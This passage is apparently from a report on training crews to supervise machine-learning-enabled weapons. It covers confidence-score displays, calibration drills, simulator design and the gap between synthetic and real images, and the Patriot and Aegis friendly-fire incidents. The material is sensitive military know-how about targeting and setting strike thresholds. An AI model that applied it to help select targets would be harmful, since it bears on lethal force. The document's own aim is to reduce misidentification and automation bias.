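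Scores can also influence how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence over many decisions, and part of the change remained when they later worked alone. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. A crew that spends months with an overconfident model could become overconfident too, even when working without it.

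The same influence can be useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practising with a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw cautious scores that understated the model's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated scores, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the labels. When they later worked alone, only the group that had seen cautious scores gave better-calibrated estimates, though all three improved about equally at telling the cells apart. Cautious scores might therefore help soldiers learn to judge vehicles by themselves, but instructors should keep them out of lessons on the real weapon, where crews need to learn how far to trust its own scores.

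### Whether to show the number

The case for hiding the score is strongest in the field. After a change of weather or region, the reliability of a score such as 87% may be unknown, but it still looks like a measurement. People follow it, and most do not notice that it is wrong. An operator with three seconds to decide can also use that time better than by reading a percentage that needs correcting for the season and the number of civilian vehicles nearby.

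But the software still compares a hidden score with the threshold to determine which boxes to show, and a box at 51% looks the same as a box at 99%. The operator loses a warning that is often useful in familiar conditions and cannot notice that scores have dropped since the unit moved.

Words and colours are a possible compromise. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, and to consider categories or suggested actions instead of raw numbers. "Check with second sensor" is easier to act on than "63%". There is little evidence on which form works best. *When Should I Trust This?* compares percentages, category labels and ordinary language in chatbots. It describes the effects of different styles as unclear and notes that people react strongly to small changes in wording. Colours carry an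 extra risk in a weapon, because an operator can mistake a green box for permission to attack.

Whether anyone has measured the model's hit rate in similar conditions matters more than how the display presents the score, because a misleading 90% is just as misleading when shown as a green label. If the rate has been measured, the display should show the score or a category based on it, preferably with the measured rate, such as "right in 7 of 10 tests over snow". If not, it should mark the score as untested or leave it out. Analysts with minutes to spare can use the full percentage and its history, but a crew with seconds probably needs no more than two or three categories, each tied to an action it has practised.

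### Exercises

In the most direct exercise, trainees write down how often they expect the model to be right in each score band, then see how often it was right in familiar conditions. They predict again before seeing results from conditions that the developers did not train the model for. The instructor needs recordings from trials in which the true identity of each object is known. The figures below are invented.

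| Score band | Typical first prediction | Correct in summer | Correct in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 70–89% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Each band should contain at least 100 labels. If the true hit rate is 80%, the rate measured from 100 labels will usually be within 8 points of it, but the rate from 20 labels can easily be off by 18. The results apply to only one version of the model, so an update needs a new table. Showing totals for each band is important because, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports, just telling people after each answer whether they were right has not improved the calibration of their own estimates in past research.

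Trainees can then practise on single labels, much as in the experiment by Li and Steyvers. They see a label and its score, accept or reject the label, and immediately learn whether it was correct. Fifty rounds take a few minutes. The instructor should start with the score alone, add the image later, and finish with rounds without feedback, since crews will rarely get feedback in action. In the rounds with an image, trainees should state their own identification and how sure they are before the score appears, so that it does not influence their confidence.

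Cards work well for teaching the effect of rare targets. The instructor prepares 108 cards that all read "tank 90%" on the front. On the back, 9 read "tank" and 99 read something else. Trainees first see a test in which nine out of ten such labels were correct. They then draw ten cards and decide which to attack before turning them over. On average, fewer than one of the ten will be a tank. The instructor explains that the same model is now being used in an area where tanks are rarer, then asks the trainees to work out what share of the labels would be correct in an area where one object in ten is a target.

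Commanders should practise setting the threshold. They choose a value for a recorded mission and see how many targets the software would have missed and how many civilian vehicles it would have marked as targets. They then choose a value for a search, a strike near a village and the defence of a base. If someone picks the same threshold for all three, the instructor can ask them to justify it by saying how many mistakes of each kind they would accept.

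A short demonstration can show trainees that a high score does not mean the scene resembles the system's training data. They point the system at objects outside its classes, such as a tent, a haystack or a cow, and write down the label and score that appear. Any object that scores above the threshold becomes an example they can remember.

The final test should use recordings that trainees have not seen, including some made in unfamiliar conditions. An examiner can compare the trainees' predicted hit rates with the actual rates, and count the wrong labels they accepted and the correct ones they rejected. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the skill lasts.

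## Training in simulators and synthetic environments

A simulator lets a crew practise with a machine-learning-enabled weapon system while the instructor chooses when it fails. Recorded clips can also show failures, but they don't change if the pilot turns back for a second look or calls off the attack. The main risk is that the simulator misrepresents the model's errors and so teaches crews to trust the model in the wrong situations.

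### Why live practice is not enough

Crews encounter too few failures in live practice. Suppose a model mislabels one object in 50 and a trainee judges ten objects per hour of live flying. In seven hours, a trainee will encounter one or two errors on average, and about one in four trainees will encounter none.

Live exercises are expensive. *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) mentions the cost of logistics, equipment and personnel, and the difficulty of getting the right weather. The US Army links live troops to simulators partly because staging long-range fires and advanced enemy weapons with real forces alone would cost too much, according to DVIDS's *PEO STRI Achieves Full Operational Capability for Warfighter-Training Readiness Solutions Task Order*. Ukrainian drone schools also start beginners on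 simulators.

Secrecy also limits live practice. An army rarely owns the enemy's newest vehicles and may not want outsiders to watch its own. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes military image collections as small and sensitive for similar reasons. Some situations cannot be staged. Testers of the F-35 fighter needed a simulator to fly against dense enemy defences that they could not reproduce in open air, according to the *2024 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

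Finally, live fire is dangerous, so no range officer would let a model steer an armed munition towards the wrong vehicle to test whether the crew stops it.

### The parts of a simulator

The scenario generator sets up the terrain, weather, vehicles, civilians and enemy, and updates them as the mission unfolds. Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a commercial program for this in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. They put people in an F-16 simulator with four uncrewed escort aircraft and sent them to attack air defences. The program supplied the aircraft, the real and decoy targets, and fishing boats that could turn hostile.

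The sensor model turns the scene into the picture a camera or radar would produce. Fokkinga and colleagues rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in a game engine, using aerial images and three-dimensional models of the buildings. They then added glare from lights at night, reflections on wet roads and the blur of moving cars. Sensor models often leave out imperfections in real sensor data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) gives as examples the drift of motion sensors, satellite-navigation signals that bounce off obstacles, and delay. Delay could matter to a drone pilot because the on-screen box marking a moving vehicle may trail behind it.

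The weapon model calculates the munition's flight and the damage it causes. If the simulated weapon is more accurate or destructive than the real one, crews will expect one shot to achieve what actually takes two.

The instructor uses the controls to change events during the mission. Scielzo and Lin built a station that let the experimenter set how accurate the escorts' combined confidence score was for each target. The experimenter could also turn boats hostile and send participants reports on whether they had judged a target correctly.

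A simulator's recorder saves each session for the debrief. For a learned system, it should record the sensor picture, the model's output, the true identity of each object and the trainee's actions, all with synchronized timestamps. The instructor can then distinguish a trainee who never noticed a wrong label from one who noticed it but pressed the stop button too late.

### The real model or an imitation

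A simulator for a machine-learning-enabled weapon also needs something to produce the boxes, labels and scores. One option is to run the weapon's own model on the synthetic sensor images. The other is to write a program that imitates the model. This program is given the true identity of every object and follows a script that sets when it makes errors. The script might have it label one tractor in ten as a tank at dusk.

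| | Real model on synthetic images | Scripted imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors come from | The model's response to the images | Rules that an author wrote |
| Unforeseen errors | Possible, but some may be artefacts of the images | None, apart from bugs |
| Instructor's control | Indirect, through weather, targets and viewing angles | Direct |
| Same errors for every trainee | Only if they all see the same views | Yes |
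| Likely false lesson | Errors are commoner, rarer or different in kind | Errors are isolated and predictable |
| After a model update | Install the new version and repeat the comparison with reality | Test the new version and rewrite the script |

Scielzo and Lin used an imitation model and had the experimenter set its scores, so every participant could face the same mistakes. This suits an examination, where giving one crew harder errors than another would be unfair. Using an imitation also lets a service train people without loading a secret model onto every training device.

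A script can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Scripted errors may also be too independent of one another. If an imitation model has a separate 10% chance of mislabeling each truck, it will mislabel all three trucks in a column only once in 1,000 times. A real model confused by snow on the roofs might mislabel all three almost as often as it mislabels one. A crew used to the imitation could take three matching labels as strong confirmation even when the snow caused all three.

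Developers can improve a simulator's imitation of a machine-learning system by basing its error rates on test results for each condition and by making related errors occur together. The imitation's accuracy then depends on the quality of those tests.

A third option is to run the real model on recordings from real sensors. This avoids synthetic images, but the crew cannot change the flight path to get a better view. Recordings are therefore best for practising recognition and checking what crews learned in the simulator.

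### How synthetic images create and hide errors

The real model's behaviour in a simulator depends on how closely the synthetic images match real ones, although using it seems more realistic than using a substitute. Engineers call the difference between its performance on synthetic and real images the synthetic-to-real gap.

Practising on synthetic images can hide a system's errors from its operator. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes a civilian detector that found 98.5% of the objects in synthetic test images but only 75.5% of those in real ones. Nearly all its detections were correct in both tests. Someone who practised on the synthetic images would see it miss one or two objects in every 100, but would then work with a system that missed about 25. The detector had learned only from synthetic images, so a weapon's model trained on real ones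 would probably behave differently.

The gap between synthetic and real images can also create errors. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, compared real and synthetic thermal images of drones. Real drones warm up unevenly, but the synthetic ones looked too uniform. A measure of sharp heat transitions was more than four times as high in the real images. The synthetic images also did not reproduce the way real thermal cameras adjust their contrast to the scene. In two of the three detector families, training on 20,000 synthetic images alone gave no better results than training on 100 real ones. In a simulator the direction is reversed, since a model trained on real images has to interpret synthetic ones, but the same mismatch could make it miss drones it would find in the field.

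Crews could learn false rules from differences between simulated and real images. Fokkinga and colleagues cite a comparison of driving scenes in which detectors performed best under overcast skies in real images but in clear weather in simulated ones. A crew that trained on those simulated scenes would trust the detectors most in clear weather rather than under overcast skies.

The computer models of the targets are another source of error. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of radar target recognition, notes that real vehicles may differ considerably from the designs used to simulate them. A tank in the field may have improvised armour, branches or a damaged gun.

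A model may give the same answer to a real image and its synthetic twin but rely on different evidence in each. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) made ten synthetic versions of each of 96 real driving scenes, ran three fixed driving models on them, and mapped which parts of each picture the outputs depended on. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic version ranked high both for similar appearance and output and for a shift in the evidence the model used. If similarity and shift were unrelated, about 13.5% of comparisons would fall into this group. Matching outputs therefore gave little assurance that the model was using the same evidence.

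Safaei and colleagues checked their method by training one copy of a steering model to rely on a small patch planted in the image and another to rely on the road. Both copies matched the original model's steering equally well, but the evidence maps distinguished them. A target-recognition model could similarly label a synthetic tank correctly because of a quirk in how the simulator draws armour. The crew would then gain confidence in an ability the model might lack outside the simulator.

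Several studies have found varied synthetic images more useful than realistic ones for training detectors, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026). The review also suggests that the gap between synthetic and real images may never close completely, because nobody can anticipate every real-world variation.

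Synthetic images are still useful for finding failures. As Hofmeijer and colleagues explain, testers can change one condition at a time, such as lighting, and see when a detector starts to fail. An instructor could search for weaknesses this way, confirm them on real recordings, and only then teach them as facts about the weapon.

### How often the simulated system should fail

A course has to show crews more failures than they will meet in action, or they will get little practice in handling them. But trainees also learn from the course how common failures are. A mission with 50 labels and a 2% error rate contains one wrong label on average. If the instructor raises the rate to 20%, there will be ten wrong labels, and a crew that comes to expect that many will reject many good labels later.

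Separating drills from full missions could solve much of this problem. In a drill, the instructor tells the crew that errors are far more frequent than in the field, and the crew practises spotting them and taking over. In a full mission, errors occur without warning at the best estimate of the real rate, and some missions contain none. The laboratory experiment in which students benefited from seeing an aid miss two of ten faults supports the use of drills, but it did not compare different error rates.

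The timing of errors may also affect trust. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, 28 people, half of them military pilots, each flew four missions with up to five suspected targets. The system recommended an attack when its confidence score was above 80%. Its advice was always correct in one mission and always wrong in another. In a third it was wrong three times and then correct twice, and in the fourth it was correct three times and then wrong twice. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 in the two missions that began with correct advice and 2.4 in the two that began with wrong advice.

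Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission. This is plausible, but the mixed mission that began badly also contained more bad advice overall, so the number of errors could explain part of the difference. They also found that trust largely reset when a new mission began. If that holds more widely, a single training session may have little lasting effect, good or bad. Instructors should at least vary when errors occur, because trainees quickly notice if they always come in the last ten minutes.

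Instructors also need a way to tell justified doubt from undue distrust. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses Okamura and Yamada's definition of overtrust and undertrust, which compares the machine's success rate, the person's success rate when working alone, and the person's estimate of the machine's success rate. People overtrust a machine when they think it performs better than they do but it actually performs worse, and they undertrust it when they think it performs worse but it actually performs better.

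Suppose a trainee working alone identifies 80% of vehicles correctly and believes that the model identifies 90% correctly. If the model's actual rate is 70%, the trainee overtrusts it. If the rate is 85%, the trainee still overestimates the model slightly but is right to think it is more accurate than they are. A simulator can measure the trainee's accuracy, the model's accuracy and the trainee's estimate of the model's accuracy by having trainees identify some vehicles without the model and then asking them to estimate its success rate. Trainees should do this separately for each condition.

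### Measuring whether the practice transfers

Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. It is negative if the simulator teaches a habit that people then have to unlearn. The transfer effectiveness ratio expresses the benefit in hours:

ratio = (live hours needed without the simulator − live hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours

Suppose trainees need 10 live hours to reach the required standard, but a similar group needs only 7 after 5 hours in the simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour has replaced 36 minutes of live training. The simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% of a live hour.

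The benefit usually shrinks as simulator time increases. If another 5 simulator hours reduce live training from 7 hours to 6, the ratio is 0.4 for all 10 simulator hours but 0.2 for the last 5. A service deciding how long to make a course should use the ratio for the last hours rather than the average. If trainees needed 11 live hours after the first 5 in the simulator, the ratio would be −0.2.

For a learned weapon, the usefulness of a transfer effectiveness ratio depends on which skills the performance standard includes. If trainees only have to fly the drone and hit a target, the simulator could achieve a ratio of 0.6 while teaching them the wrong rule about weather. The live hours would probably not reveal this, because they contain so few model errors. A service therefore needs a separate test of error handling that uses real recordings, with trainees randomly assigned to learn with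 or without the simulator. No transfer effectiveness ratio for operators of a learned weapon system appears to be public.

### What US programmes have published

The US Army's Synthetic Training Environment is a group of training systems for units of many sizes. It includes a three-dimensional map of the globe and a transportable simulator for crews of ground vehicles and helicopters, according to HigherGov's *Synthetic Training Environment Refinement & Prototyping*. NTSA, a US association for training and simulation, reports that the simulator covers vehicles such as the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter and can train anything from a squad to a battalion. The Army was still planning a contract for it in 2025, with a tentative award date between July and September 2026, according to a briefing by PEO STRI (2025), the Army's office for simulation and training.

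The most detailed public results concern devices for live exercises. DOT&E's *Synthetic Training Environment Live Training Systems (STE-LTS)* describes a February 2024 demonstration of training versions of hand grenades, Claymore mines, two mortars and the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. DOT&E judged that the devices could improve training, but found that they differed slightly from the real weapons in how soldiers used them and in their effects. Breakdowns and faulty connections to the training centre's network also made the exercises less realistic. DOT&E told the Army to fix these problems before production, and the Army ran a follow-up test that August.

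None of those five weapons uses a trained model to choose targets. The Stinger device is the closest to air defence, and its users still have to identify aircraft themselves. Even so, the results are a warning, because the mistakes of a model that changes several times a year will be harder to imitate than the effects of a grenade.

Staff who approve targets may also get a better simulator. During an exercise at Fort Bragg in August 2025, the Army tried a new system for simulating large forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *PEO STRI Experiments With Cloud-Based Next-Gen Constructive Training Platform*. Palantir, the company behind Maven, took part. Such a system could plant outdated records in a target list and count how many the staff catch, but the Army does not appear to have published any such test.

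Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, has studied trust more directly, using dogfights in which software flies the aircraft while the pilot attends to the wider battle. DARPA says on its *ACE* page that the programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust. Calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, since calibrating trust in a poor system means lowering it. Taylor makes the same point in slides about a virtual-reality dogfight simulator built by the company SoarTech. ACE used SoarTech's technology in its first phase, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

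Pilots who tried the SoarTech simulator liked an indicator showing whether the software classified its position as offensive or defensive. An estimate of the chance of winning was harder to provide, because it had to be reliable to be useful. The designers expected a warning of sharp turns to be more valuable in real flight, where pilots feel the forces. A headset cannot reproduce those forces, so it may be a poor tool for judging how pilots will respond to them.

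ACE later moved to flight tests, in which software flew an aircraft in dogfights with a safety pilot on board. Officials said the software generally performed well but withheld its record of wins and losses (Breaking Defense, 2024). In another experiment, partly funded by ACE, pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while researchers simulated the software's control of the aircraft. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports that a system for guiding the pilots' attention improved their performance, raised their trust and reduced their workload. Higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it.

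Live flight with simulated weapons is a useful compromise between full simulation and training with live weapons. In a test that the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) ran with Lockheed Martin, a person in one jet assigned targets to two AI-controlled jets. The aircraft were real, but their mission systems and weapons were simulated. This setup lets crews experience real motion and radio problems, and instructors can still introduce false targets without endangering anyone.

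These programmes have produced more evidence about equipment and trust than about what operators learn. Scielzo and Lin write that training for teams of people and machines lacks defined competencies, proficiency requirements and effective environments for rehearsing missions. They work for CAE, which sells simulators, so they have a commercial interest in making this claim, but the US directive leaves the same gaps in competencies and standards.

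### Validating the simulator and keeping it current

US defence practice divides the approval of a simulation into three steps. Verification checks that the software does what its designers specified. Validation checks that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulation for a particular purpose. A simulator good enough for teaching pilots to launch a drone may therefore be unfit for teaching them when to doubt the labels that the drone's software assigns to objects.

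To check whether a simulator reproduces a model's real behavior, validators would need to run the same model on real scenes and synthetic copies of them. Fokkinga and colleagues did this with ordinary traffic and found that simulation can approximate a detector's real performance. A weapon trainer should also match the real pattern of errors, including which objects the model misses, what it confuses them with and how its scores change with the weather. If the patterns agree in summer but not in snow, the simulator's accreditation should cover only summer, and instructors should use recordings to teach how the model behaves in snow.

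Validating a simulator requires real images, but simulators are used partly because real images are scarce. Fokkinga and colleagues describe checking a simulation without a large set of labelled real images as an unsolved problem. Independent checks may also become harder to get. The US Government Accountability Office warned in June 2026 that the push to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The audit was about weapons testing, but simulator designers depend on the same test results.

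No public US rule appears to require a service to update its simulators when it updates the model in the weapon. Other parts of a simulator are already difficult to keep current. Army research slides that NTSA published in 2026 describe the upkeep of synthetic terrain as cumbersome. A related question arose with the Boeing 737 MAX about how closely simulators matched the changed aircraft.

A simulator that runs the real model can receive a new version within a day, but the earlier validation does not automatically carry over, because the new version may respond differently to the same synthetic images. If the simulator only imitates the model, somebody has to test the new version and rewrite the script, and until then crews will practise on errors that may no longer exist. The simulator should therefore show which version it represents and warn the instructor if the unit's weapons carry a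 different one. It should also keep the old version, so that the instructor can run both on the same recordings and list every label that changed, including those that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

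## Qualifying crews: the Patriot and Aegis experience

Air-defence crews have worked with highly automated weapons for about four decades. The US Army and Navy formally test these crews before sending them to war, but crews from both services have shot down friendly aircraft, and a Navy crew shot down an airliner. The investigations that followed show what a crew can lack even after years of formal training.

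### How a crew qualifies

Soldiers first learn individual tasks, such as reading a radar display or reloading a launcher, and an instructor checks each task against a written standard. They then practise drills together until each person knows what the others will do and say. Next, an evaluator from outside the crew scores its performance in graded exercises. A crew that passes can take its turn on operations. The qualification lapses after a set period or when key members leave, and the crew has to take the test again.

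The Army's published gunnery programme for the Patriot air-defence system arranges these steps in twelve "tables", each a set of tasks with conditions and standards. The first four cover basic skills, the next four bring crews up to qualification, and the last four train larger units together. Some Patriot crews reload launchers, while others sit at the radar screens and decide what is flying towards them. A checklist and a stopwatch test reloading well, but they are a poor test of judgement because a crew can follow every step on time and still fire at the wrong aircraft.

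The Navy certifies a ship first and then the group it will fight with. In a cycle of about three years, a ship goes through maintenance and then basic training, in which outside trainers certify it in one type of warfare after another. It then exercises with its carrier strike group, the ships and aircraft that deploy with an aircraft carrier. A large final exercise helps determine whether the group is ready to deploy. In Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), a senior official said that fleet commanders certify only units that are "manned, trained and equipped" for their mission, and that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

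### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that this logic did not suit the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot defends.

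On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply, did not identify the jet as friendly. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen in the jet. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

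The US investigation concluded that the jet's IFF was probably not working. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), the British investigation also criticised the rules of engagement, the criteria Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, and a lack of communications equipment that cut the crew off from the wider air picture. It found shortfalls in training certification and an unrealistic training environment. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, and a deliberate pause might have given the system time to correct its classification.

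A person may well have approved the shot at the Tornado. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. The Tornado was probably one of these incidents, because Hawley says Patriot was in automatic mode during the later shootdown.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode,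 it fired once a launcher was ready. The missile's own seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of the non-existent target, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Testing the battery crew alone would not have found this weakness, because it arose from two groups each knowing only part of the situation.

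The shootdowns also led the Air Force to withdraw the Army Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles during the invasion.

### Friendly traffic and training for a different war

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine enemy ballistic-missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack. About 60 Patriot units were operating, which created millions of opportunities for a friendly aircraft to be mistaken for a threat.

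Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, two of them against friendly aircraft. If the units had tracked friendly aircraft a million times in all, two fatal misclassifications would be an error rate of one in 500,000, far too low for an ordinary trial to detect. Nearly a fifth of the engagements were still against friendly aircraft because, as with confidence scores, real targets were rare.

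Training had prepared Patriot crews to face many enemy targets at once. A platoon leader quoted by Shukla said the simulated air battles were unrealistic and so busy that crews learned only to react. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to rely on the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a description of operators as biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Those habits make sense against a mass missile attack, where hesitation can be fatal. But in 2003 most aircraft in the sky were friendly, so crews needed to ask whether an alarm was plausible.

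### Why drills did not produce expertise

In 2004 the head of the Army's air-defence centre, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley then led an Army Research Laboratory investigation and concluded that the Army had trusted the Patriot system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. The Army had treated supervising an automated weapon as an easier version of operating a manual one, when it was a different job.

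After the 1991 war, the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. Courses concentrated on getting crews certified for the operational rotation. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking, and units took success in those drills as proof that a crew was ready. Hawley calls the resulting crews brittle, like the software, because both coped with expected situations and failed in ambiguous ones. In his view, a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require the crew to do.

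Hawley's diagnosis was based on more than hindsight, since he had written a paper on the risks of automated air defence in 1992. Years later, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the invasion.

Hawley proposed longer, hands-on training built around "tough cases" that stretch a crew's understanding of the system. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. He also wanted them to stay in the job long enough to become good at it, which the Army's routine reassignments prevented. By 2017 the Army had adopted only part of what he proposed.

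| Problem in 2003 | Position in 2017, according to Hawley |
|---|---|
| Crews assumed the system was right | The Army accepts that it can be wrong and teaches crews to question its classifications |
| Too little checking before a shot | More oversight of decisions to fire |
| Training omitted such incidents | Training includes similar incidents |
| Courses were too short | No substantial increase in length |
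| Soldiers left the job too soon | Still a problem |
| Crews failed in unfamiliar situations | Similar errors still occur in tests of software upgrades, especially when events go off-script |

The last row suggests a problem with the Army's partial reform. Once instructors add the Tornado incident to the course, crews can learn to recognise that particular incident, and even a tough case becomes a routine drill after ten repetitions. Similarly, the laboratory students who practised with missed alarms got better at catching them but not at spotting wrong diagnoses. Instructors therefore need a steady supply of new cases, and examiners should use some that no crew has seen.

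If all 20 scenarios in an exercise contain real threats, a crew that fires every time scores 100%. The same crew scores 50% if ten of the scenarios contain only friendly aircraft, and so does a crew that never fires. Examiners should therefore report firing on friendly aircraft separately from failing to fire on real threats.

Nobody has tested whether training on tough cases would have prevented either shootdown, and Hawley doubts how much training can do. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. His doubts weaken the case for relying on operators but not the case for training them better, since the Army had not fully tried his approach.

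### The comparison with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from warships, and Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to study how organisations shape automation bias. Both can identify, track and fire at incoming threats without human action, but the two services chose to use that ability differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Most automated setting | Fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a person stops it | The same |
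| Control over automation | Automatic mode is mostly all or nothing | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification, removal of false tracks and firing |
| Preferred use | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | Decisions by people; several qualified sailors help to identify a track |
| Message of the training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment fails, and the crew is responsible |

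Kahn and colleagues describe Patriot as biased towards the system and Aegis as biased towards the human. Aegis's separate settings are an advantage for training. A captain can automate the removal of weather clutter, where a mistake is usually less serious, and leave the decision to fire with the crew. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has few chances to influence what the system does.

The evidence for better Navy training is thinner and comes largely from a 1991 training manual. The manual warns that IFF may malfunction and advises crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and the contact does not reply correctly, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. A crew could therefore follow the Navy's sceptical approach and still shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The study lists certification among the choices that shape automation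 bias but does not compare the tests that Army and Navy crews had to pass.

The missions also differ. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for people to take part directly, and he wants Patriot to keep its automatic mode for mass attacks. Some of the contrast between the services may therefore come from the threats they expected.

### USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

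On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, much longer than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado.

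On the *Vincennes*, the crew's spoken reports contradicted the data on the screen, and more trust in the display would have saved the airliner. Someone needed to notice the contradiction and say so loudly enough for the captain to hear. The case is therefore evidence against any course that teaches operators only to distrust the machine.

The second case involved the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which in December 2024 was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. The group had just carried out its first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen and had spent hours shooting down missiles and drones. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, two of the carrier's F/A-18s were coming in to land. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back and saw the jets as "unknown".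 The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) also reports.

Shukla's timeline, drawn from the Navy's redacted report, puts the detection at 23:23 and the first missile at 23:24. The second missile followed about 40 seconds later. The first jet's crew ejected safely before the first missile destroyed their aircraft, and the second missile missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

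Three people on the cruiser, including its captain, were involved in the decision to fire, in keeping with the Navy's preference for human decisions. According to Breaking Defense, investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's doctrine was more sceptical than the Army's, but its sailors still made the mistake that the Army's doctrine was thought to encourage.

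The equipment had failed repeatedly before the shooting. The ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before, as Shukla notes, and nobody reported five more in the last five hours to the strike group. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. Yet the sailors on watch at the time of the shooting did not know that IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

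The crew also had little recent practice with the people it was protecting. TWZ reports that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The crew took no part in planning the strike and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. A strike group official told investigators that the joint training before deployment had been too rushed to learn from, and wished that the group had sailed together for more than two days.

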